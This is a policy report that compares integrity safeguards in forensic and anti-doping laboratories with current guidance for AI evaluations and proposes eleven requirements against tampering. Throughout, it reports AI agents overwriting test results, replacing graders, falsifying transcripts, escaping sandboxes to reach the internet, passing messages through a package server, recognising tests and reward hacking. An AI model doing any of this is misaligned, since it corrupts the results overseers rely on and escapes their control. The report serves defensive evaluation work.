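Randox tested blood and other samples for most British police forces. In January 2017 it looked into an anomaly in a forensic report and told the police that someone had manipulated quality-control data, which show whether a test is working properly. Its Manchester laboratory was accredited, and according to Randox, numerous audits by the accrediting body had missed the manipulation, as had other forensic companies and defence experts. Randox has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the laboratory kept its accreditation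 until after the company had come forward. It lost it on 21 March, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests*.

The authorities treated most of Randox's drug tests from 2013 to 2017 as potentially unreliable, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Toxicology tests in court proceedings*. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *National operation to retest manipulated forensic samples continues* (2018) reports that more than 10,500 cases may have been affected. By the end of 2018, courts had overturned more than 40 drug-driving convictions and police had dropped over 50 investigations, Chemistry World (2018) reported.

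The Week's *Dozens of offences quashed after forensic manipulation* reports that about 3% or fewer of the retested samples had originally given flawed results. But only retesting could show which results were wrong, and laboratories could not retest samples that had degraded or been destroyed under the storage rules.

No criminal trial has tested the allegations. In November 2024 police ended their case against seven suspects at Randox and a second company, Trimega, citing an "unprecedented mass of materials" and a lack of money to analyse it. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (2024) adds that the regulator gained statutory power to investigate only in July 2022, after the case had begun.

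### Announced tests and Houston's blind tests

Analysts normally know when they are taking a proficiency test, and that makes a large difference to their scores. The US Centers for Disease Control compared announced and disguised tests in the same clinical laboratories. Most laboratories scored perfectly on the announced tests but at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. For the announced tests, laboratories used their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or sent the sample to another laboratory.

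The Houston Forensic Science Center began disguising test samples as real cases in 2015, starting with four blood samples. The laboratory said this went beyond what accreditation requires (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that do casework, runs the programme.

To make a drink-driving case, the division buys blood with a known alcohol content and packs it in the evidence kit that the police use. It invents a suspect, fills in the forms, and reserves a real police case number that fits the current sequence. It names a cooperating officer as the person requesting the test. The kit then goes to the police property room, so it gets the same kind of barcodes and custody record as real evidence. Case managers collect the kit and handle most questions from the police, so analysts have few chances to discover that the case is fake.

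Other evidence is harder to imitate. For fingerprints, volunteers handle everyday objects, and the local sheriff's office adds their prints to a database under false names. For firearms, the section manager fires borrowed guns into a water tank. This leaves the bullets cleaner than those from real cases, and the manager once fired into a cow's liver instead.

Analysts who correctly report a fake case win a $10 gift card, and those who guess wrong owe the director a dollar. Their reports have shown the quality division what to fix in the fake cases. Blood analysts noticed that the handwriting was neater than that of real police officers, so the staff preparing the cases started writing with their other hand. One fingerprint specialist spotted a fake because the prints on a crowbar didn't match the way people hold one.

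*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the centre submitted 973 blind samples from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 of those as tests, about one in 18. In a Dutch police laboratory, firearms examiners recognised three of 21 blind tests because each of those three contained cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual in real requests.

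Houston's blind tests found no wrong results in the three sections for which *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* gives details. By the end of 2018, analysts had correctly completed 381 blood-alcohol cases, 141 fingerprint samples and 25 firearms cases. With 95% confidence, the error rate for blood alcohol is below about 0.8%, but the rate for firearms could be as high as 11%. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of the first 317 blood samples contained no alcohol.

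A perfect record also depends on what counts as an error. By June 2021 the firearms section had no unsatisfactory results in 51 blind cases, but examiners had answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. The laboratory also sets its own tests and chooses their difficulty, so an outside body would be better placed to judge it, although the Dutch experience suggests that outsiders would struggle to make convincing fake cases without help from local police.

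Blind tests of this kind would probably have caught Dookhan, because a chemist who skips tests will sooner or later report a drug in a harmless powder. If 3% of Randox's results were wrong, 100 disguised samples of the same kind would have had about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. Woods might have passed, since an analyst can delete quality-control data and still report the right answer.

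### How much accreditation helps against dishonest insiders

Critics could fairly conclude from the Colorado and Randox cases that accreditation certifies procedures but misses determined insiders. Colorado's laboratory had undergone a full reassessment months before an intern found the problem. An assessor who checks a sample of files against the rules may not notice that an analyst has neatly removed a failed test from one of them.

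The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) gives the critics some support. In Britain, assessors had inspected all 149 sites that deploy crime-scene investigators, even though each police force used the same procedures at all its sites. The regulator found that accreditation did not match the aims of regulation and gave its own statutory code precedence. It also suspended the accreditation requirement for crime-scene work from October 2025 until April 2027.

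The Massachusetts laboratory was not accredited, so its case is not evidence against accreditation. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General partly attributed the laboratory's lack of uniform procedures to its lack of accreditation, and recommended mandatory accreditation for all the state's forensic laboratories. Assessors might well have objected to a chemist approving audits of her own work. They would have had less influence over managers who ignored warnings, as Colorado's managers did even though their laboratory was accredited.

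Defenders of accreditation can reply that it creates the records that later expose misconduct. If a laboratory must keep both original and amended data, a deletion leaves a gap, and the intern in Colorado found one that was five years old. Records also let the bureau review more than 10,000 of Woods's cases, a figure from Westword's *Disgraced Colorado crime analyst's case review is six months delayed*. Without them, the state could not have identified which convictions to re-examine. An AI evaluator could cheaply keep both original and amended versions of its logs and scores, since it has no physical samples to store.

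Accreditation does not fully explain this, because Dookhan's unaccredited laboratory also kept the logbook that exposed her. Good records also help only when someone reads them with a specific suspicion and has the authority to act. Colorado had Woods's data in 2018, when it investigated her and sent her back to work. The evidence therefore supports accreditation as a way to make misconduct traceable, but gives little reason to rely on it for detection. Accreditation may also deter some analysts from misconduct, though there is no way to count how many.

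People inside the laboratories noticed the misconduct in all three cases, and in Massachusetts and Colorado they had raised concerns years before anyone acted. That changed in Massachusetts once they could report to someone new. The state police took over the laboratory on 1 July 2012, and two employees asked to speak to the new director in private on 3 July.

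## What current rules ask of AI evaluators

Assessors can hold a forensic laboratory to a published standard, though they may miss what a dishonest analyst has deleted. AI evaluators, by contrast, have mostly voluntary guidance, some of it still in draft. It includes plenty of advice on stopping a model from cheating but very little on proving that test records are genuine.

### Who is bound by what

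The main American guidance on running benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary, and CAISI calls them preliminary. They apply to agents as well as language models and cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

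A newer NIST draft, SP 2400-801, covers "uplift", or how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February 2027 as the deadline for comments on the draft, and uses CAISI's new initials, CAISSI.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its own voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the framework's text, measures or starting date. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the framework dealt with tampering.

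Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group, which used to call itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI announced the document on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

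The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Agentic evaluations are out of its scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them too. It refers readers to other documents, including the January draft of NIST AI 800-2, for sandbox configuration and other problems specific to agents. The document therefore gives the least coverage to the tests that models can most easily tamper with.

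The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign commit to its terms to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As the International Network points out, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". This means the result must be correct for the test itself, hold outside the test, and be the same when someone repeats the work.

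### What evaluators should do about tampering

CAISI's advice is the most specific. NIST published it in late 2025, along with the log review that found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark. CAISI recommends preventing agents from "editing files and resources used in scoring", and gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, which restores its test files before grading. Wang and colleagues later bypassed that protection using a file that the benchmark did not restore.

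CAISI also suggests adding tests the agent does not know about, deleting version histories that reveal the solution, and fixing bugs that allow unintended solutions. It now runs its own coding evaluations fully offline. Its hacking evaluations still allow agents to install software packages and visit approved websites. That was a sensible compromise in 2025, because installing packages was the most common reason for agents to go online. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server in July 2026, so an evaluator who allows package installs today also has to secure the server.

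Evaluators should tell the model "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". CAISI found that its own instructions had not done this. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden models to look up any further information about a flaw, although it considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers do. It had also never told models that they had to use the specified flaw. CAISI now allows the download and warns models that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's automated reviewers.

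CAISI wants evaluators to enforce these rules by reading transcripts. Evaluators can discard the affected runs if violations are rare, or add a language model that marks such runs as failures if violations are common. OpenAI did not enforce its ExploitGym rules this way.

The reviewers in CAISI's own system worked better when they had the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. CAISI deliberately set the reviewers to flag too much at first, such as any internet search, and then narrowed the criteria by hand.

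The International Network has a shorter list of precautions. It warns that models "may exploit implementation loopholes", for example by disabling a failing test or finding a solution file left in the test environment. It recommends turning off internet access where the task does not need it, sandboxing carefully and using language models to scan the transcripts. It also recommends that evaluators check a sample of the scanners' findings against human judgement.

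All this advice depends on the transcript being a reliable account of the run. Neither CAISI nor the International Network discusses models that falsify their own transcripts, as agents did in at least 96 of the transcripts METR read. An evaluator could follow every recommendation on transcript review and still be reading false tool outputs.

A score obtained by tampering would fail the EU code's requirement of internal validity, whichever part of the pipeline the model had attacked. Unlike a list of loopholes, this broad wording covers attacks that nobody has seen yet. But it only helps if the developer discovers that the result is invalid.

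### Custody of tasks and logs

The guidance on hidden data is brief. The International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a developer has trained its model on them. CAISI suggests that benchmark designers release written solutions only on request. NIST has gone further with AITE, a testing programme that withholds the test data from models before the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connects the launch with renewed scrutiny of testing after the Hugging Face incident. However, the programme will begin with models that interpret images and text, rather than agents that break into servers.

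The International Network is more thorough about logs. It advises evaluators to retain "full evaluation logs", including the model's inputs, its outputs and what happened in the test environment. It also advises them to keep the logs of any language model used for grading, and to record the model's version, the company that served it, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation software.

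A provider may serve a compressed or misconfigured version of a model without saying so. The International Network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's scores or other published evaluations and investigating large differences, which would expose a crude substitution but could miss one that changes scores only slightly.

Evaluators should also agree on their experiments before they set up the model. The International Network regards this step, called preregistration, as best practice. Evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another that they have not looked at. These steps make it harder to tune a test until it gives a convenient answer. They resemble the cryptographic commitments described earlier, but evaluators don't have to give a hash to an outsider, so readers have to trust that they followed the steps.

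CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts and gives SWE-bench as an example. The project stores logs of the runs on its leaderboard, so when people discovered that models could find solutions in the version history, they could use the logs to work out how many earlier results were affected. Where the tasks must stay secret, CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset.

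But neither document calls for a hash chain, a copy of the logs held by someone else, a recorder outside the sandbox or any other safeguard against false or altered logs. METR has since argued, in a post of 6 October, that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as "security-critical infrastructure", because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

The evaluator's own computers need protection too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for running public models. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly exposed. They failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses. The attackers were outsiders, not models under test, but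 an evaluator that holds secret tasks for several developers is an obvious target. Neither CAISI's advice nor the International Network's document covers such attacks.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The documents differ most on evaluator independence. CAISI's advice does not address it, and the International Network writes for outside evaluators without setting conditions on their finances or their ties to developers. The EU code commits its signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models as well. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one.

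Developers have also made their own arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has given METR unusually generous terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to block publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material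 and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These redaction terms are narrower than those for an assessment METR published three weeks later, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

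OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope may matter more than the redactions, since the agreed questions for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

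Under both arrangements, the evaluators work with records that the developer creates and stores. Employee-like access should still be much better than receiving a selection of files, as METR did at first in the Hugging Face investigation, because the evaluators can search for whatever is missing. But if an agent or staff member has already altered a log, the evaluators see the altered version.

Access also lets outsiders test the recording and monitoring systems. According to METR, one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results.

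Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. Anthropic's definition of independence includes holding no equity in the company under evaluation, but that requirement would not address social ties.

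The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority and the bank cannot dismiss them. METR can do little more than publish. Publishing still has some value, as METR's disagreement over the early warning threshold shows. METR's finances are less of a worry than its social ties, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

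### Investigations after an incident

A standing team of evaluators may not have the access or time to investigate when something goes wrong. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to METR's summary, the proposal covers the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings.

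METR tried this the following month, but OpenAI limited what it could examine and publish. A voluntary proposal cannot prevent such limits, because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the investigation. CAISI's advice and the International Network's document do not cover who should investigate such an incident or who should preserve the evidence in the meantime.

### Accreditation for AI evaluators

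Neither document calls for evaluators to be accredited, under ISO/IEC 17025 or any other standard. If NIST wanted to change this, it could build on NVLAP, its existing programme for accrediting laboratories in other fields.

Some people want NIST to prepare for a more formal system. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), written in response to the draft, argues that evaluation results increasingly influence credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address evaluations done for certification. The Box Commons is little known, and its comment is more a request for guidance than a plan for accrediting evaluators.

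Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the discussion of auditing has run ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 must validate their methods, so the lack of settled methods is a serious obstacle to accrediting anyone for such tests. It is a much smaller obstacle to accrediting how evaluators handle evidence, because an assessor can check who could edit a log without knowing how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

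### The guidance compared

The table leaves out the NIST drafts and the private access agreements. "Implied" marks safeguards that follow from the EU code's requirement that results be valid and reproducible.

| Safeguard | CAISI's advice | International Network | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the tested model | Absent | Advised | Implied |
| Keep hidden data secret | Advised | Advised | Implied |
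| Stop the model from altering the verdict | Advised | Advised in general terms | Implied |
| Keep or share full logs | Advised | Advised | Implied |
| Show that logs are truthful and unaltered | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Use an independent evaluator | Absent | Absent | Required, with exceptions |

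## Integrity requirements for AI evaluations and the objections to them

The eleven requirements below are meant to stop tampering and, unlike current guidance, to show that a test's records are genuine. They are this report's own synthesis of lessons from the 2026 incidents, the attack experiments and the laboratory cases, and no standards body has adopted or tried them as a set. They are for high-stakes tests, such as those used to help decide whether a company can safely release a model. Someone comparing two coding assistants needs only a few of them.

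Some recent proposals overlap with these requirements. The closest, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the AI system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so excellent records cannot make up for an auditor who reports to the developer. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes four levels for records of agent runs, from a structured record to a signed and time-stamped one in a log that only accepts additions. A record at the top level could still contain false entries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes levels of assurance for audits of whole AI companies.

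### The eleven requirements

| Requirement | Failure it answers | Laboratory practice | How to test compliance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the exact model and keep a copy for retesting | METR tested early versions of o3, which readers could have mistaken for the final one | Laboratories store samples and retest them years later | Match the copy's hash to the register and repeat some runs | The developer usually holds the copy |
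| 2. Commit to the tasks and grader before the run | An evaluator could change the rules after seeing the scores | WADA bars laboratories from applying a newly lowered limit to samples collected earlier | Compare the files with hashes that outsiders hold | A bad test stays bad |
| 3. Decide the verdict outside the model's reach | Models overwrote test results and replaced graders | Athletes take no part in the analysis | Attack the grader with a model that has read its code | Weak tests still accept bad work |
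| 4. Record from outside the sandbox and send copies to an independent holder at once | Agents falsified tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts | WADA compared Moscow's database with an earlier copy | Plant a false output and see whether the outside record exposes it | An agent that reaches the host can falsify later entries |
| 5. Share no writable service between runs | Agents left messages and passwords on a package server | Each urine sample has its own sealed bottles | Ask agents in separate runs to exchange a word | Some tests need live services |
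| 6. Check that tasks can be solved | Agents stuck on impossible tasks built July's message board | Laboratories validate a method before using it | Rerun a stored solution to each task | Nobody may have solved the hardest tasks |
| 7. Insert blind checks | Cheating and missed tampering can look like normal runs | Houston hides test cases among real ones | Let an outsider keep the list of checks and compare it with the findings | Models may recognise the checks |
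| 8. Give a named person the duty to stop a run, and fix in advance what voids it | OpenAI's on-call staff let June's run continue | ISO/IEC 17025 makes laboratories define who can halt faulty work | Stage an alarm at night and time the response | Someone has to notice the problem first |
| 9. Keep the tested model and its relatives away from the evidence | METR analysed July's attack with a model that had taken part | A second team judged the Sochi caps without knowing the first team's view | Check the reviewing model's origins | Unrelated models share some blind spots |
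| 10. Disclose every departure from the plan | A single score can hide voided runs and changed settings | Laboratories that cannot meet a new WADA rule in time must tell their clients | Compare the published report with the outside record | Readers may not know which departures matter |
| 11. Accredit evaluators, with a real power to suspend them | Developers can restrict or dismiss outside evaluators | WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory | Inspect without notice and publish every suspension | Accredited laboratories have missed misconduct for years |

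### What the requirements involve in practice

Evaluators do not always get the final model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses doing most testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier, but leaves open how similar they would have to be to the final model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time.

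A stored copy is useful only if someone can run it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the July attack. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant METR could not query it to run new experiments. The register should therefore record who can unlock the copy and under what conditions.

The ban on shared writable services includes some that may not look shared or writable. In July, agents could leave messages by making download requests, because the package server kept a trace of each request that other agents could see. The connection to the tested model can also be a shared service, since some providers offer file storage or web search through it. SplitBench, by Houlamy and colleagues, blocks such features by default.

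Checking that tasks can be solved is often easy. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. After a long search for a solution, it tried to break through the package server. Anyone who had attempted the task under the same restrictions would have noticed the missing files within minutes. But to confirm that a hard hacking task can be solved, the evaluator needs a working solution from an expert. If nobody has one, the evaluator should say so in the results and let the model report that it is stuck.

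OpenAI has since adopted a version of the stopping rule. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. Deadlines like this start only when someone notices a problem. In a post on outside cyber tests, OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of detecting it, but the tests had begun three days earlier.

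The evaluator should also decide beforehand which events void a run. Otherwise it could discard only the runs whose scores it dislikes, and a developer would have good reason to object.

Keeping the tested model's relatives away from the evidence matters because models of one family tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a formula for this from reliability engineering. Suppose all the related reviewers miss a share g of the tampering for a common reason, and each independently misses a share q of the rest. The share that k reviewers all miss is then

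g + (1 − g)qᵏ

If related reviewers all miss the same 20% of tampering (g) and each independently misses 30% of the rest (q), one reviewer misses 44% of the tampering and three together miss 22%. Adding more of these reviewers can't reduce the share missed below 20%. Adding one unrelated reviewer that also misses 44% would cut the 22% to about 10%, if its mistakes were independent of theirs.

AI judges probably would not be fully independent of one another. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. People should therefore read part of the evidence too.

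METR's experience shows why an evaluator might still use a model related to the one under test. Sol's safety filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI switched them off for METR. A competitor's model might refuse to read hacking transcripts, and the developer might refuse to send them to a competitor. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so the transcripts would not go to a competitor, and the model may not refuse to read them, but it is usually weaker than the model under test. Sol was still not a safe choice, because its search for falsified tool records missed those of the agent that had started the message board.

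The way evaluators count reward hacking can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when METR removed the successes that involved reward hacking. Readers need both figures and the reason for the difference.

They also need to know what the records cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what the evaluator left out. They cite a survey of public web addresses that excluded 82 addresses because the tool might have read only part of the page. A transcript that stops early also shows only part of what happened.

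### How many blind checks an evaluator needs

An evaluator can run a blind check on the model by giving it a task that looks ordinary but has no permitted solution, then watching whether it breaks the rules. An outsider can also test the evaluator by planting doctored transcripts among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers find.

If a model breaks the rules in a share p of its runs, the chance that it behaves in all of k independent checks is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows how many checks bring that chance to 95%.

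| Rule-breaking rate | Origin of the rate | Checks needed | Checks needed if reviewers miss half the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1% | GPT-5.4 in AISI's hacking tests | 20 | 41 |
| 7.8% | Claude Mythos Preview in the same tests | 37 | 76 |
| 0.3% | Successful cheating in CAISI's Cybench logs | 998 | 1,996 |

Blind checks are practical for finding common rule-breaking but poorly suited to finding rare cases. Detecting rule-breaking that occurs at a rate of 0.3% requires 998 checks, more than the 898 tasks in ExploitGym.

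The third column optimistically assumes that reviewers detect every case. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors missed roughly half the cheating on larger software projects. NIST calls AI tools for transcript review "still relatively nascent" and expects evaluators to combine them with manual inspection. An evaluator could measure its own detection rate by planting transcripts that contain known cases, then use that rate in the calculation.

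The calculation also assumes that the model cannot recognise the checks. A model that recognised half of them and behaved well on those would double the number of checks needed, just as careless reviewers would. At a rate of 7.8%, both problems together would raise the number from 37 to 153. Houston's analysts seldom recognised their disguised cases, but recognition is a realistic worry with models. OpenAI's playbook describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had a reason to underperform. In 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples.

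The checks must also be independent. If an evaluator makes 37 checks from ten templates and the model behaves identically on every check from the same template, the chance of catching a 7.8% rate falls from 95% to 56%.

Finally, the model has to break the rules as often in the checks as in ordinary tasks. Impossible tasks tend to raise the rate, so fewer checks are needed. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of impossible software tasks despite strict instructions, and at that rate four checks are enough. But this rate shows how the model behaves when it is stuck, so an evaluator cannot use it as the cheating rate for the whole benchmark.

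### One cyber test from receipt to publication

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to measure how well a new model turns known software flaws into working attacks. The figures in this example are invented.

The developer delivers the model, and the evaluator registers the model's hash, the harness version, the reasoning allowance and the safeguards that the developer has switched off. The developer keeps an encrypted copy of the model. An accrediting body holds part of the key, so the developer cannot quietly replace the copy with another version. The agreement sets out when the developer and the accrediting body must unlock the copy for a retest.

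The evaluator starts with 200 tasks. An engineer runs a stored solution to each one under the restrictions the model will face. Twelve solutions fail, mostly because files are missing, so the evaluator drops those tasks. It also adds 40 blind checks, which are tasks in which the specified flaw cannot lead to the flag. Because impossible tasks provoked attacks in July, the evaluator adds these only after a separate team has tried and failed to break out of the sandbox. The model can report any task as faulty.

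Before the first run, the evaluator sends the accrediting body hashes of the tasks, the grader, the list of blind checks and the rules for voiding runs. A run is void if the model reaches another run or an outside address. If the model reaches the host machine, every run on that machine since its last clean start is void.

Each run gets its own virtual machine, which loads software packages from a read-only disk instead of a package server. Each target has a random flag, so agents cannot work it out from a formula as they did in ExploitGym. When the model stops, the evaluator shuts down the virtual machine and keeps only the attack program the model submitted.

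The evaluator runs this program against a fresh copy of the target with a new flag, and against another copy with the specified flaw fixed. A trusted machine outside both environments compares the flags. The model passes only if its program succeeds on the flawed copy and fails on the repaired one. This check enforces the rule that OpenAI announced in July but did not check compliance with, and it does not depend on a transcript. A program could still be written to behave differently on the repaired copy, so people read every program that passes.

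A recorder on each host sends its entries directly to the accrediting body. At 02:10 on the second night, one recorder logs an unexpected program. The duty officer still cannot explain it by 02:40, so the officer pauses all the tests. The accrediting body's log shows that the agent in run 117 had reached the host two minutes before the alarm. The evaluator voids that run and five others on the same machine, rebuilds the machine and repeats all six with new flags.

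Two people and a model from an unrelated developer then review the transcripts. The accrediting body has planted 20 doctored transcripts among them, and the reviewers find 17. They also find that the tested model broke the rules in 3 of the 40 blind checks. That suggests a rate of 7.5%, but with so few checks the true rate could be between about 2% and 20%. The tested model passes 71 of the remaining 188 tasks, but the reviewers disallow four of those passes because the attack programs had recognised the repaired copy.

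The evaluator publishes a score of 67 out of 188 (36%). It also gives the original count of 71 passes (38%), because some of the disallowed attacks may reflect real ability. It reports the dropped tasks, the night-time escape, the repeated runs and the results of both kinds of blind check. If it left out the escape, the accrediting body could find it in its own copy of the log and suspend the evaluator.

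### How far the comparison with laboratories holds

A stored copy of a model is easier to retest and verify than an athlete's second urine sample. Urine degrades, and each test uses some of it up. An exact copy of a model can go through thousands of tests in several places, and its hash shows that it is the same model as the original. Investigators of the Sochi doping samples had no such check, so they had to look for salt and foreign DNA as signs of tampering.

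A retest still has to reproduce the conditions of the original, a problem that a laboratory measuring salt in urine does not have. The same model can give different answers from run to run, and its score depends on its tools and how long it is allowed to work. OpenAI's playbook cites a test by AISI in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

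Someone trustworthy must also hold the copy. Developers have good commercial and security reasons not to give outsiders their most valuable models, but a copy that only the developer controls is open to tampering, as the B samples stored at Moscow's anti-doping laboratory were. Splitting the copy's encryption key between the developer and an outside party is a compromise, and it helps only if the accrediting body watched the developer make the copy.

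The seal on a urine sample mainly keeps people from tampering with the sample, but a sandbox must also keep the model inside it from tampering with the evaluation. This danger grows as models improve, so a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's.

The comparison with anti-doping is weakest on who runs the tests, because AI developers often test their own models, whereas athletes do not own anti-doping laboratories. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, describing the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes outside assessments as a complement to the work of internal teams.

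The Moscow laboratory is a closer parallel to a developer testing its own model than an ordinary laboratory is, because the people in charge there also had an interest in the results. The most useful requirements for such tests give an outsider something before the results are known, such as a hash of the test or a live copy of the log.

### Isolation and realism

AISI left its July tests online because, according to OpenAI's post, it wanted agents to find their own tools and work in conditions closer to those of a real attacker. OpenAI's playbook argues more generally that a test does not measure an ability if it needlessly prevents the model from showing it. For dangerous abilities, this is a serious objection, because a score that is too low could lead a company to release a model it should hold back.

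Isolation seems to have little effect on scores for ordinary coding tasks. Houlamy and colleagues had two models attempt their 180 converted tasks twice with the original graders and twice under SplitBench, which limits network access and switches off web search. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 tasks with the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 both times with the original graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. Isolation may affect hacking tests more, since real attackers look things up and download tools.

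An evaluator can put a large library of tools and documentation inside the sandbox. If that is not enough, the evaluator can run a closely supervised online test and report it separately. The online test needs clear rules. AISI had not told its agents how they could use the internet, and it sees this as a possible cause of the incident.

Evaluators who choose to isolate a model must check that the isolation works. The testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a white paper on running such tests securely.

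### Secret tasks and outside checking

Outsiders cannot judge whether a test is good if its tasks are secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should maximise transparency by default and let others replicate their work where feasible. According to AISI's summary, the paper allows evaluators to withhold sensitive material, such as hacking datasets, to prevent misuse and to keep it out of training data.

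Much less has to stay secret than evaluators might think. In SplitBench, the only secrets are the hidden data and a random number that the operator chooses for each run. Anyone can read the grading code. SplitBench also stores the evidence for each verdict, so an auditor can recalculate the score later.

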